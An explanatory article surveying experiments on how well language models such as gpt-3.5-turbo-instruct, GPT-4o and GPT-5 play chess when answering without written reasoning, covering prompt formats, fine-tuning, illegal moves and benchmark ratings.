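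GPT-4o's recovery also weakens the idea that chat training or competing data had wiped out the skill in OpenAI's models. Three examples are far too few to teach chess, so GPT-4o must already have had most of the skill. In the second post, dynomight combined the two lines of evidence into the theory that OpenAI trains its base models on more or better chess games than the developers of open models do, and that its recent base models would play excellent chess if the public could use them for plain text completion. OpenAI offers only the chat versions, which play worse by default. The claim about base models fits the evidence, but outsiders can't check it directly.

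### The same game in one block or in many messages

If a poor prompt hides the skill, training on the task might be expected to bring it out whatever the prompt looks like. The researcher Theodore Chapman tested this with gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model, in *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024). He stopped real games at random points and asked for the next move, using two main ways of presenting the game:

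- In the block format, one user message contained all the moves so far, as in "1. e4 e5 2. Nc3".
- In the turn format, the moves alternated between user and model, so that the user "said" e4, the model "said" e5, and so on.

Both contain the same information, and a human player would hardly notice the difference. Chapman used Stockfish 16 to measure how often the model made illegal moves and the average "regret" of its legal moves, a measure much like centipawn loss.

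Before any fine-tuning, the share of illegal moves ranged from about 5% with the best prompt to a little over 25% with the worst, and the turn format produced more illegal moves than the block format. If errors are independent, a 5% rate gives an 87% chance of at least one illegal move in a 40-move game, close to the 93% of games in which Acher saw this model fail.

Removing a request to play at 2,000 Elo from the prompt made almost no difference, but repeating the task at the end of the user's message helped a great deal. Adding sample outputs to the instructions made results much worse, which seems to contradict dynomight's success with examples. But one of Chapman's three samples was "aRxd3#", which is not valid notation (it should be "Raxd3#"), and none of them came with a position. Dynomight's examples paired a list of moves with a valid reply. The quality of the examples may well explain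 the difference, though neither experiment was designed to test this.

Chapman then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each prompt using *best-of-N* fine-tuning, in which a model makes several attempts at each task and trains on the best one. Most of the earlier differences among the block-format prompts disappeared, and the five fine-tuned models increasingly chose the same moves. The models trained on the turn format formed a separate group with more illegal moves. Even after fine-tuning, they matched the fine-tuned block models' moves less often than the block models had before fine-tuning, so training on the two formats evidently led to different ways of playing.

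None of the fine-tuned models played legally as often as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, whose moves were illegal only about 0.1% of the time with White and 0.25% with Black. Chapman concluded that either the chat format or chat training was holding the model back under every prompt he tried. But gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's prompt also included a PGN header with two grandmasters' ratings and a result in which its own side had won, while the chat model's game records had no header. On regret, the best chat prompts were statistically indistinguishable from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The chat model's disadvantage may therefore come more from illegal moves than from worse choices among legal ones.

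The experiment was meant as a warning about safety evaluations. Evaluators sometimes fine-tune a model on a dangerous task and treat the result as roughly the best performance anyone could get from it. Chapman argued that this is unsafe if a trivial change of format can make a fine-tuned model perform well below its potential, especially since many outsiders trying many formats might find a better one.

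The post's original title was *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, which commenters thought claimed too much. One commenter, Fabien Roger, suspected that the effect was specific to GPT-3.5's chess. If OpenAI had trained the model on a huge number of games in one notation, it might play worse in a different layout, just as GPT-4 gets worse when it has to write in base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. Most tasks don't have a single dominant format like this.

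Roger also thought that more examples might close the gap, and that OpenAI's fine-tuning service might not change the model much, since it probably adjusts only a small set of added parameters. Another commenter pointed out that fine-tuning can fail for mundane reasons, such as an unlucky random seed. Chapman gave the post its narrower title, which summarizes his evidence better.

In January 2024, however, an OpenAI employee posted on X about fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on chess. As dynomight understood the post, 100 examples were enough to raise the chat model to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. This is hard to compare with Chapman's result without knowing the format and whether "level" meant legal play, strength or both. If the report is accurate, it supports the view that the chat model had kept its chess knowledge.

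OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was already playing well in September 2023, four months before the post. A commenter on dynomight's blog nevertheless called this work the real reason for the model's skill, and assumed that OpenAI had added the examples to its instruction-tuning data.

### The suspicion of a hidden chess engine

Some readers thought the simplest explanation was that OpenAI had cheated. In the Hacker News discussion of *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, swiftcoder suggested that OpenAI had decided chess was a benchmark worth winning, built a special case for it into this one model, and dropped it from later models when the publicity faded. Another user suspected that the model had merely learned to recognise a chess game and pass it to an engine. One of dynomight's commenters offered to bet money on this.

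The suspicion has some basis. One old model played far better than its successors, and OpenAI has never explained why. OpenAI may also have had a motive, since someone had added a chess test to its public collection of evaluations about six months before the model came out. Another Hacker News user linked to this addition as proof, but it shows at most that someone wanted to measure how well models play chess. That person may not have worked at OpenAI, because the company invited the public to contribute tests.

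The best evidence that the model doesn't use a chess engine is that it sometimes makes illegal moves. Any normal engine generates the legal moves before it chooses one, so it would not have made even the few truly illegal moves in the games of *Debunking the Chessboard*. The often-quoted figure of 16% of games with illegal moves is weaker evidence, because most of these cases were answers such as "1-0", which a program between the model and an engine could also produce.

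The kind of bad move the model makes suggests that it imitates game records rather than using a chess engine. Bad moves alone would be weak evidence, because Stockfish can be set to blunder on purpose. But Carlini describes a game in which the model gave up a rook for an attack that didn't work, the sort of hopeful sacrifice that human players make. The model's reply to the Bongcloud and its trouble with false game histories also suggest imitation. A model that imitates game records would be sensitive to the style of earlier moves, which an engine ignores because it bases its choice on the position.

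OpenAI also had little to gain from secretly using a chess engine, since it never advertised the model's chess ability, which outsiders discovered. The skill doesn't require an engine either. ChessGPT learned to play from game records, and the DeepMind team's much stronger network uses no search. In the second post, dynomight also rejected the cheating theory.

No one has produced any evidence for the subtler possibility that OpenAI attached a second neural network trained on human games. None of this rules it out, because such a network could also make illegal moves, respond to the style of the game and sacrifice rooks for nothing. But it would not explain why GPT-4o, a different model, came close to the same level after three examples and a copy of the game.

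## Chat models with reasoning switched off

Most tests of chat models show the model a position, ask for a move and then continue the game, without giving examples or having the model copy out the game first. Researchers have tested only a few chat models in full games without letting them reason. Those models, all from 2024 and 2025, played about as well as a random player.

There is little direct evidence on how well chat models play board games with reasoning switched off. Several public comparisons separate "reasoning" from "non-reasoning" models, but a non-reasoning model can still write out an analysis before it moves unless the tester forbids it.

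### ChessArena's four modes

One test does forbid it. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *ChessArena*, ran a competition of more than 800 games among 13 language models, a random player and the chess engine Maia-1100. A model enters in one of four modes:

- In Bullet, the model must reply with a move and nothing else. The program rejects any answer that contains reasoning.
- In Blitz, which is for non-reasoning models, the model may write an analysis first if it "chooses" to.
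- In Standard, which is for reasoning models, the model produces a chain of thought before the move.
- In Blindfold, the model sees no position, only a conversation in which the user reports the opponent's moves and the model's own replies are its earlier moves. It may reason as much as it likes.

In the first three modes, the prompt contains the position in FEN and the last ten moves. The model answers in UCI notation, which gives the starting and destination squares, as in e2e4. The prompt may also list all the legal moves, and including the list matters as much as the mode.

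Only Bullet, which bans written reasoning, tests immediate moves. Five models have Bullet ratings: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B. Liu and colleagues class all five as non-thinking, so there should be no hidden reasoning either. Most answers followed the ban, and DeepSeek-V3 broke it most often, in 3.4% of its answers.

A model that fails to give an acceptable move is told so and can try again, up to five times. If the rejected answer stayed in the conversation, any analysis in it could have helped with the next attempt. There were so few violations that this can't have changed the results much.

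### The Bullet games

Liu and colleagues used Glicko ratings, a refinement of Elo that also keeps track of how uncertain each rating is. Every player starts at 1,500. The five Bullet entries, all of which had the list of legal moves, finished around the random player:

| Player | Rating | 95% interval | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,583 | 1,485–1,681 | 7 | 41 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 1,568 | 1,409–1,725 | 2 | 17 | 9 |
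| Random player | 1,524 | 1,425–1,621 | 91 | 126 | 67 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,452 | 1,334–1,569 | 0 | 28 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,382 | 1,224–1,540 | 1 | 16 | 5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 1,369 | 1,261–1,476 | 6 | 27 | 13 |

All five intervals overlap the random player's. About 70% of the models' 184 games were draws, mostly long ones, because the models seldom managed to checkmate an opponent. They won 16 games, seven by checkmate and nine because the opponent ran out of attempts to give a legal move.

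The random player's rating also overstates how well it plays. It won 91 of its 284 games, but 87 of those wins were forfeits by language models that could not produce an acceptable move, and only four were checkmates. A model with a lower rating has therefore not necessarily chosen worse moves.

A second test by Liu and colleagues avoids this problem. They took 1,000 positions from the competition's games, asked each model for one move, and recorded how often the move was legal and how often it was among Stockfish's top three. These are the Bullet results, with the random player and Maia-1100 for comparison:

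| Player | Legal, with list | Legal, no list | Top three, with list | Top three, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.7% | 74.0% | 25.0% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.6% | 75.2% | 22.5% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 66.2% | 18.8% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 95.9% | 69.1% | 17.8% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 80.6% | 56.3% | 16.1% | 12.7% |
| Random player | 100% | – | 14.8% | – |
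| Maia-1100 | – | 100% | – | 78.3% |

With the list, every model found a top-three move more often than the random player did, although DeepSeek-V3.1's margin could be due to chance. So the models know something about chess when they answer at once, but very little compared with Maia-1100, and apparently too little to win games.

### What the ban on writing costs

Liu and colleagues conclude that forbidding written thought severely impairs the models' chess, and their game ratings support this. All four models that played both Bullet and Blitz with the list of legal moves were rated higher in Blitz, by 103 points for GPT-4.1, 114 for Qwen3-235B-A22B, 171 for DeepSeek-V3 and 202 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though each difference is uncertain on its own.

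The results for single moves are less consistent. GPT-4.1 picked a top-three move 25.0% of the time in Bullet and 25.9% in Blitz, which is no real difference. Without the list, three of the four models tested in both modes gave legal moves more often when they had to answer immediately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, gave legal moves 75.2% of the time in Bullet and 68.4% in Blitz. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 gave legal moves more often when it could write first.

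One explanation is that models may write little even when they are allowed to write more. In Blindfold games without the list, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V3 mostly just continued from the last move in the conversation. In one example, GPT-4.1 had moved a bishop to h3 on its previous turn, and its whole answer was to move the same bishop to e6, so it effectively moved immediately. If GPT-4.1 also wrote little in Blitz, the two modes would have tested nearly the same thing.

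Alternatively, a short analysis may lead to a worse move, because a model that misreads the FEN in its first sentence may build on the mistake. Liu and colleagues didn't publish the length of the Blitz answers alongside their quality, so it's hard to choose between these explanations.

### What the list of legal moves does

The clearest case is Liu and colleagues' own model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on chess discussions and stronger models' analyses, then used reinforcement learning with Stockfish's top moves as the target. In Blitz, 0.2% of its answers were illegal moves when it was given a list of legal moves, and 30.7% when it was not. Its rating was 1,776 with the list and 1,472 without it, though each figure comes from only 16 games. The model's training examples contained written analyses of around 500 tokens, so its moves are not immediate.

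Without the list of legal moves, a model's rating mostly reflects which player first fails to produce a legal move. With the list, the fine-tuned model won seven games, all by checkmate, drew nine and lost none. Without it, the model won seven and lost nine, and every game ended because one side could not produce a legal move. The losses came after six moves on average. All 48 of DeepSeek-V3's Blitz games without the list also ended in a forfeit by one side or the other.

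All the rated Bullet entries played with the list of legal moves, so there is no full-game rating for chat models that must answer at once and work out the legal moves themselves. The single-move test gives some indication of how they would do: without the list, the five models failed to give a legal move in between 25% and 44% of the positions.

For four of the models, the list of legal moves seems to do little except replace illegal moves with ordinary ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's legal moves in Bullet were top-three moves 23% of the time with the list and 24% without it.

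GPT-4.1, by contrast, found more top-three moves without the list of legal moves (28.7% against 25.0%), even though a quarter of its answers were then illegal. The same thing happened in Blitz, so it probably isn't chance, and it fits what dynomight saw when listing the legal moves for OpenAI's chat models.

The notation used for earlier moves also matters. In a side test without the list, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the move history in PGN instead of UCI, and its share of top-three moves rose from 26.2% to 34.5%. The test was in Blitz, but the result suggests that OpenAI's models can play better than they do with the competition's standard prompt.

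### Forty-four losses to Maia-1100

Maia-1100, a neural network trained to play like human amateurs, won all 44 of its games against the language models, 40 by checkmate and four by forfeit, in an average of 21 moves. Liu and colleagues estimate that it would be rated about 1,600 on real chess sites.

Only seven of the competition's entries played Maia-1100, and most of them could reason in writing. One of these, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, lost all eight of its games against Maia-1100. GPT-4o, the only Bullet entry of the seven, also lost all eight, and these make up all but one of its losses in the Bullet table. The result therefore mainly shows how weak the models of early 2025 were even with reasoning, since only GPT-4o's eight games were played with immediate moves.

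Those eight games are still informative because Maia-1100 is almost level with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on the Lichess leaderboard. If GPT-4o were as strong as Maia-1100, it would have a 1 in 256 chance of losing eight games in a row, ignoring draws. So GPT-4o, when it answers immediately from a FEN, is almost certainly weaker than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct when it continues a game record. The two models were also prompted differently, and dynomight's results suggest that a better prompt would close much of the gap.

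Maia-1100 won every game in the competition, so its rating there, 2,220, doesn't reliably measure its strength. A perfect score can't determine an Elo rating any more than losing every game can. Glicko still produces a number because it starts each player at 1,500 and limits how far each game moves the rating.

A rating of 514 for a small language model has the same defect. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected SmolLM3-3B, a general-purpose model with little chess training, to the network of a strong chess engine. To measure how much the engine network contributed, they also trained a version without it, which received the position as a plain list of pieces and squares. They rated this version at 514, with an asterisk. Another model has the same rating and asterisk, and a note there explains that it lost all 32 of its games.

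The weakest of the eight opponents was rated 1,978. Ignoring draws, even a player rated 1,700 would lose all 32 games about one time in six. The figure of 514 is therefore best read as a sign that the model lost every game, not as a measure of how much weaker it was than its opponents.

On 1,000 tactical puzzles, the version without the engine network avoided a serious mistake on the first move 9.7% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the version with it. Bhaskar and colleagues trained both versions to write an explanation before naming a move, so writing out analysis first evidently doesn't make up for a small model's limited knowledge of chess.

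### LLM Chess and its dialogue

Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, tested far more models, over 50 of them, but in a way that mixes chess with a test of following instructions. The model doesn't simply receive a position. For each move, the program opens a new conversation and offers three actions:

1. `get_current_board` shows the board as a diagram made of chess symbols.
2. `get_legal_moves` lists the legal moves in UCI notation.
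3. `make_move`, followed by a move, plays that move and ends the turn.

A model typically retrieves the board, then the legal moves, and then chooses one. It has at most ten exchanges per move and three attempts at each exchange to name a valid action. If it runs out of either, it loses the game. It receives the earlier moves only in a variant of the test.

In the first stage, each model played 30 games with Black against a random player. Among the 44 models that scored anything at all, the averages were:

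| Type of model | Won by checkmate | Drawn | Lost by checkmate | Lost by failing the dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (15 models) | 45.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| Non-reasoning (29 models) | 0.7% | 24.6% | 2.8% | 71.9% |

Most of the gap in this table comes from the dialogue, but the non-reasoning models also did badly in the games they completed. Excluding games lost through invalid answers, they won about 2.5%, lost 10% and drew the rest, against an opponent with no skill at the game. The reasoning models won 60% of their completed games and lost none.

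The best non-reasoning models had no trouble with the dialogue but almost never won. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max drew 29 of its 30 games and lost the other. GPT-4o drew 27, lost two and won one. Their games averaged nearly 200 half-moves, the maximum allowed, so most of these draws were games that reached the limit without a winner. In contrast, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had beaten a random player in almost every game it completed.

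Kolasani and colleagues also used Stockfish to grade individual moves, counting a move as a blunder if it cut the estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini, their example of a non-reasoning model, blundered on 31.3% of its moves. It found the engine's best move 4.1% of the time, about as often as a player choosing at random among 25 legal moves would. The reasoning model o4-mini, on medium effort, blundered on 4.2% of its moves and found the best one 19.5% of the time.

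The non-reasoning results are probably close to a measurement of immediate moves, but they don't meet the definition. "Non-reasoning" here means only that the developer does not advertise the model as a reasoning model, so the model could still analyse the position in its reply before naming an action. Even a model that wrote nothing but the three commands would usually have gone through several exchanges before its move, which gives it extra forward passes, much as copying out the game does.

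The dialogue also lowers scores. When Kolasani and colleagues put the board and the legal moves in the prompt and left `make_move` as the only action, the score of o4-mini on low effort rose from 73.3% to 96.7%, counting draws as half a win. xAI's Grok 3 Mini rose from 61.7% to 71.7%. They tried this only with reasoning models. Non-reasoning models failed the dialogue three times as often, so they might gain more without it, but the completed games suggest that they would mostly draw games they now lose.

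### Whether newer versions play better

In the comparisons so far, newer versions of a model have not consistently played better than older ones, which suggests that chess skill without reasoning does not rise steadily with general ability.

DeepSeek-V3 and its successor DeepSeek-V3.1 allow the cleanest comparison, because Liu and colleagues gave both the same 1,000 positions and the same Bullet prompt. The newer model did worse on every measure. With the list of legal moves, it gave a legal answer 80.6% of the time, against 98.9% for the older one. It also did worse on a measure of move quality that compares the model's move with the average legal move:

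$$\text{advantage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{Q_i(\text{move}) - \bar{Q}_i}{\bar{Q}_i}$$

Here $Q_i(\text{move})$ is Stockfish's estimate of the win rate after the model's move in position $i$, and $\bar{Q}_i$ is the average of that estimate over all legal moves. DeepSeek-V3 scored +11.3% and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored −8.0%, so the newer model looks worse than a random player.

An illegal move counts as a win rate of zero, which contributes −100% to the average. DeepSeek-V3.1 failed to give a legal move in 19.4% of the positions, which took 19.4 percentage points off its score. On the positions where it did give a legal move, its advantage works out at about +14%, compared with about +13% for DeepSeek-V3. The newer model chose moves about as well as the older one but failed to give a legal move much more often.

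Which of the two models does better also depends on the mode. In Blindfold with the list, where both could write, DeepSeek-V3.1 found a top-three move 26.0% of the time, compared with 19.2% for DeepSeek-V3.

In Acher's games, OpenAI's chat models clearly improved from gpt-3.5-turbo to GPT-4, at least in playing legally. After that the trend is harder to see. GPT-4.1 came out later than GPT-4o, but their Bullet ratings of 1,583 and 1,568 are indistinguishable. In its Bullet games, GPT-4.1 chose a top-three move 45.0% of the time, compared with 34.4% for GPT-4o, so it may be somewhat stronger. However, the two models faced different opponents and therefore different positions, and GPT-4o had to play Maia-1100 eight times.

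Comparing ratings from different tests is misleading here because their scales differ. A random player is rated 1,524 on the scale Liu and colleagues used, but −122 on the one Kolasani and colleagues tied to Chess.com ratings. Liu and colleagues rated GPT-4.1 at 1,583 and Acher rated GPT-4 at 1,305, but that difference of nearly 280 points is not evidence that GPT-4.1 plays better.

The random player plays the same way in both of the newer tests, so it allows a rough comparison between them. GPT-4o scored 48% against it in one test and finished 44 rating points above it in the other, well within the margin of error. The tests used different prompts, board formats and rules about writing, so their agreement is some evidence that the result isn't a quirk of either one.

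*LLM Chess Ratings Over Time*, from the ChessBench project, plots the ratings of models from eight developers by release date and marks each model as reasoning or non-reasoning. As with the LLM Chess results, the label describes the type of model, not how much it wrote before a particular move. Measuring progress in immediate play would require a controlled comparison, in which a tester gives successive versions the same prompt and makes sure that none of them reasons first.

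The models in ChessArena and LLM Chess date from 2025 or earlier, so neither test can rule out a large recent improvement in play. The Lichess leaderboard includes newer models, but in November 2026 gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct still ranked highest among those that moved without reasoning.

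## Illegal moves and unfamiliar positions

Without a list of legal moves, the chat models in ChessArena failed to give a legal move in at least a quarter of the positions. A model has to work out where the pieces stand from a game record or a FEN and then apply the rules, and it can go wrong at either step.

### Three common errors

The simplest error is to move one piece illegally through another. After 1. e4 e5, White can play Qh5 because the pawn's advance has opened a diagonal for the queen. After 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6, the same move is illegal because White's own knight on f3 blocks that diagonal. A model that has learned to associate Qh5 with these pawn moves, but doesn't take the knight into account, may play it anyway.

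A model can also move a piece that has left the board:

```
1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 a6 4. Bxc6 dxc6 5. Nxe5
```

White has just taken a pawn on e5. Replying Nxe5 would be illegal, because White captured Black's c6 knight on move four and Black's other knight, still on g8, can't reach e5. The move looks natural because a knight on c6 normally guards that pawn. To avoid the error, the model has to combine two earlier moves, the one that put a knight on c6 and the one that removed it.

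Leaving the king in check is the hardest of the three errors to avoid. After 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 d6 4. d4, Black may not play Nxd4, because the knight on c6 is shielding the king on e8 from the bishop on b5. One move earlier the knight could have moved to d4, because the pawn on d7 also blocked the bishop. The model therefore has to work out the position after the move and whether any enemy piece could then capture the king.

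A model given a FEN doesn't have to replay the game, but it can misread the string. In the row "r1bqkbnr", a model that skips the digit will put the bishop on b8 instead of c8. It may then apply the rules correctly to the wrong board. An illegal move alone doesn't show whether the model misplaced a piece or misapplied a rule.

### How the tester's rules change the rate

Even a low rate per move adds up over a game. With a rate of $p$ per move and independent errors, the probability of at least one illegal move in $n$ moves is

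$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p$ = 0.5% and $n$ = 40, this comes to about 18%.

How many games it loses as a result depends on the tester. The table applies three common rules to a game of 40 moves:

| What happens after an illegal move | If 0.5% of answers are illegal | If 5% of answers are illegal |
|---|---|---|
| The model loses at once | 18% of games lost | 87% of games lost |
| The model gets one retry, then loses | 0.1% of games lost | 9.5% of games lost |
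| The program plays a random legal move | no games lost, 0.2 random moves per game | no games lost, 2 random moves per game |

The retry figures are based on the assumption that the second answer is independent of the first. This is probably too optimistic, because a model that is wrong about where a bishop is will likely make the same mistake again. Replacing illegal moves with random legal ones removes them from the results, but the errors still show up as weak play, since two random moves can easily lose a game.

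Instant forfeits can also make the rate of illegal moves per move played look too low. A weak model's games end early, so the test covers mostly openings, where models are most reliable.

### Common, unusual and random positions

How much the rate depends on the position is the subject of the study by Pleiss and colleagues. They assembled 500 positions of each of three kinds:

- Common positions come from well-known openings. Each occurs at least 1,000 times in Lichess's database of more than 2.7 million master games.
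- Unusual positions are the result of ten random legal moves by each side from the start of the game. None of them is in the database.
- Random positions have two kings and up to ten other pieces per side, placed on random squares. Most would be very unlikely or impossible in a real game.

Each prompt gave the position in FEN, asked for the best move, and warned that an illegal move would count as a failed attempt. The model had to write the move in UCI notation, then the same move in SAN, and then the rationale. The main results use the SAN move, and by that point the model had usually already named the starting and destination squares. Naming the squares isn't analysis, but it does make the UCI move the more immediate answer.

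GPT-3.5 gave an illegal move in 74.7% of all positions, GPT-4o in 41.5% and GPT-5 on minimal effort in 33.8%. When the move is taken from the UCI field instead, the rates are 80.3%, 36.7% and 29.7%, so the notation has some effect, raising the rate for GPT-3.5 and lowering it for the other two.

The differences between the three kinds of position are much larger. The last three columns give the average centipawn loss of the legal moves only:

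| Model | Illegal, common | Illegal, unusual | Illegal, random | Loss, common | Loss, unusual | Loss, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% | 54 | 394 | 749 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% | 36 | 325 | 535 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% | 26 | 292 | 537 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal thinking | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% | 12 | 136 | 439 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% | 13 | 318 | 392 |
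| GPT-5, moderate effort | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 9 | 70 | 186 |

The GPT figures come from the UCI field and the others from the SAN field, so small differences between companies mean little. The losses for Gemini and Claude are derived from the published averages by removing the penalty for illegal moves. Some entries are based on very few moves. For example, GPT-3.5 produced only 21 legal moves in the 500 random positions.

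Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o certainly moved without reasoning first, because GPT-5 and Gemini can do some hidden reasoning even at their minimal settings. Claude's 72.0% includes cut-off answers that began with analysis. Excluding them lowers the figure to 54.3%, which is still far above Claude's 17.0% on unusual positions.

On common positions, the models' legal moves were decent. GPT-5 lost an average of 26 centipawns, about a quarter as much as the random player. On random positions, Pleiss and colleagues found that none of the three GPT models did better than the random player, even with illegal moves left out.

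In one of the random positions, White is in check and has a pawn on b7, one step from promotion. Stockfish moves the king out of check, after which Black can't stop the pawn. GPT-3.5 tried to promote the pawn immediately, and GPT-5 on minimal effort tried to capture with a knight. Both moves are illegal because they leave White in check. GPT-4o tried to move from b7 to g7, which is also illegal. With moderate effort, GPT-5 got out of check with a different capture, but this loses the pawn and therefore the game. The random player chose the same capture.

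### What reasoning adds

Moderate reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss, including penalties, by 72%. It eliminated illegal moves in the common and unusual positions and cut their rate from 65.0% to 12.4% in the random ones.

The model also used far more tokens on unfamiliar positions. It averaged about 3,400 for a common position, 11,800 for an unusual one and 17,000 for a random one. Pleiss and colleagues divided the percentage improvement by the number of tokens and found a gain of 22.5% per 1,000 tokens in common positions but only 3.8% in random ones. They suggest that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorised knowledge.

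That measure can't support the suggestion. A loss can't fall by more than 100%, so a model that spends 17,000 tokens on a position can gain at most 5.9% per 1,000 tokens, even if it then plays perfectly. With 3,400 tokens, the ceiling is about 29%. Most of the drop in this measure therefore comes from the longer reasoning. The fall in illegal moves is better evidence, and it counts against the suggestion. When given enough tokens, GPT-5 made legal moves in all 500 unusual positions, none of which is in the database.

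### Is it memorisation?

Pleiss and colleagues conclude that the models depend on patterns tied to familiar positions and haven't learned a general representation of chess. They consider the illegal moves their strongest evidence. Good moves may be harder to find in an unfamiliar position, but the rules don't change, so anyone who has learned them should still follow them. They do not claim that unfamiliarity alone causes the decline, since the three kinds of position also differ in other ways.

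One important difference is how often the side to move is in check, which happens in 54% of the random positions, 3.4% of the unusual ones and 0.4% of the common ones. Check makes most otherwise legal moves illegal. Suppose a player reads every board correctly and knows how the pieces move, but never notices a check. If nine out of ten of the moves this player makes while in check fail to deal with it, they will break the rules in about 49% of the random positions, 3% of the unusual ones and 0.4% of the common ones. Their rate of illegal moves would rise steeply even though they know all three kinds of position equally well.

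The models' errors largely fit this pattern. Depending on the model, 57% to 97% of the illegal moves in random positions came when the side to move was in check. GPT-5 on moderate effort gave an illegal move in 21.9% of the positions with check and 0.9% of those without (about two of 230). It therefore seems harder to judge whether a move is legal in the random positions that Pleiss and colleagues used, although they argue that it is no harder.

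Checks don't explain the whole increase. In positions without a check, GPT-4o's illegal-move rate rose from 32.7% in the unusual positions to 51.7% in the random ones. The rise from common to unusual positions is even better evidence of this, because few positions of either kind involve a check and both have nearly all their pieces. Gemini's rate rose from 0.2% to 8.2%, Claude's from 2.2% to 17.0% and GPT-5's from 3.0% to 21.0%. Familiarity, or something closely related to it, clearly affects whether a model follows the rules.

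Unfamiliarity may affect how well the model reads the position rather than how well it knows the rules. The study used only FEN. The FEN of a popular opening appears on many web pages and has long runs of identical letters that are easy to recognise, whereas the FEN of a random position is an unfamiliar mix of letters and digits. Tokenizers may make this worse, since they split text according to how often character sequences occur. Bhaskar and colleagues found that their model's tokenizer split the names of squares inconsistently, so they added a separate token for each of the 64 squares and 12 types of piece. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge the tokenizer problem but argue that a model which needs familiar text to read a board is failing to generalise. That is a fair judgement of the whole system, but it doesn't establish whether the model misreads the board or doesn't know the rules well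 enough.

*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025), a benchmark of 3,500 chess questions, provides direct evidence of misreading. With reasoning enabled, GPT-5's wrong answers included misplaced knights and pieces that weren't on the board. Adding a list of the pieces and their squares to the prompts, which already contained the FEN, significantly improved overall performance. GPT-5 didn't answer immediately even with reasoning off, when it wrote about 1,236 tokens per question. But a model that misreads a FEN when it can write at length first is unlikely to read it better when it has to answer at once.

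"GPT-3.5" in this study is the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo, so its 82.4% on unusual positions is not evidence about the completion model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The completion model hardly ever gave an illegal answer in Acher's games that began with random moves, but it had the full game record, including those moves, whereas the chat model had only a FEN. Each unusual position has a move list, but nobody seems to have tested a completion model on these positions with the lists. The random positions can't be tested this way, because no game led to them.

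The study also has no human baseline. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment by Eyal Reingold and Heather Sheridan in which both experts and novices made errors less than 1% of the time when looking for double checks, even when letters replaced the usual piece symbols. But those players could see a board. A fairer comparison would give people the FEN as text and ask for an immediate move, without letting them set up the pieces. Many would probably make illegal moves, and would make more illegal moves in random positions.

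A better experiment would vary how familiar a position is while keeping its difficulty the same. Lichess describes tests that did this by transforming positions geometrically while preserving the relations between the pieces. A model that understood the position should give the transformed version the same evaluation. The method would also work for studying illegal moves. If neither side can castle, a position and its left-to-right mirror image have the same number of legal moves and the same checks, but the original may be common in real games and the mirror image almost unknown. If a model made more illegal moves on the mirrored boards, difficulty would be unlikely to explain the increase.

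Pleiss and colleagues also report that progress is slowing. GPT-4o reduced the average loss in unusual positions by 35% compared with GPT-3.5, and GPT-5 reduced it by another 11%. But this trend is based on three models from one company, and Gemini 3 Flash, released four months after GPT-5, had less than half of GPT-5's average loss on the same positions.

### Small models that keep track of the board

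It is easier to study whether a model can learn to track a board from game records in small models, because researchers can control the training data and examine the model's internals. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture only on chess games. The games were in UCI notation, which allowed a simple test. The researchers gave the model a game, added a starting square such as f1, and checked whether the piece on f1 could legally reach the square the model predicted next.

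Given the piece that moved next in the actual game, the model named a legal square for it 74.0% of the time after training on 15,000 games and 97.7% after 200,000. Accuracy fell to 91.9% for other pieces that could legally move, probably because real games contain few such pointless moves. A variant was trained on games with letters for the pieces occasionally inserted, so that it could be asked where, say, a knight stood. After 200,000 games, it gave a correct square at least 99.6% of the time.

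The remaining mistakes show which parts of the task are hard. Out of 1,000 questions about the piece that moved next, the number of errors fell as follows:

| Error | 15,000 games | 50,000 games | 200,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the piece as if it were another type | 168 | 16 | 1 |
| Moves it through or onto a piece in the way | 48 | 30 | 10 |
| Leaves the king in check | 40 | 25 | 12 |

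The model soon learned what kind of piece stood on a square. Blocked paths and checks took much more data, since each depends on several pieces at once. Even the best model left the king in check in 8 of the 53 answers where it was already in check, though it exposed the king in only 4 of the other 936. These positions came from ordinary games, so checks can be difficult for a model even in normal positions. This strengthens the suspicion that checks account for much of the steep rise in the random positions.

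Researchers can't tell from a model's answers how it arrives at them, so they train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a particular fact from the network's internal activations. A simple probe can't compute the board position itself, so a correct answer from the probe suggests that the network has already computed it.

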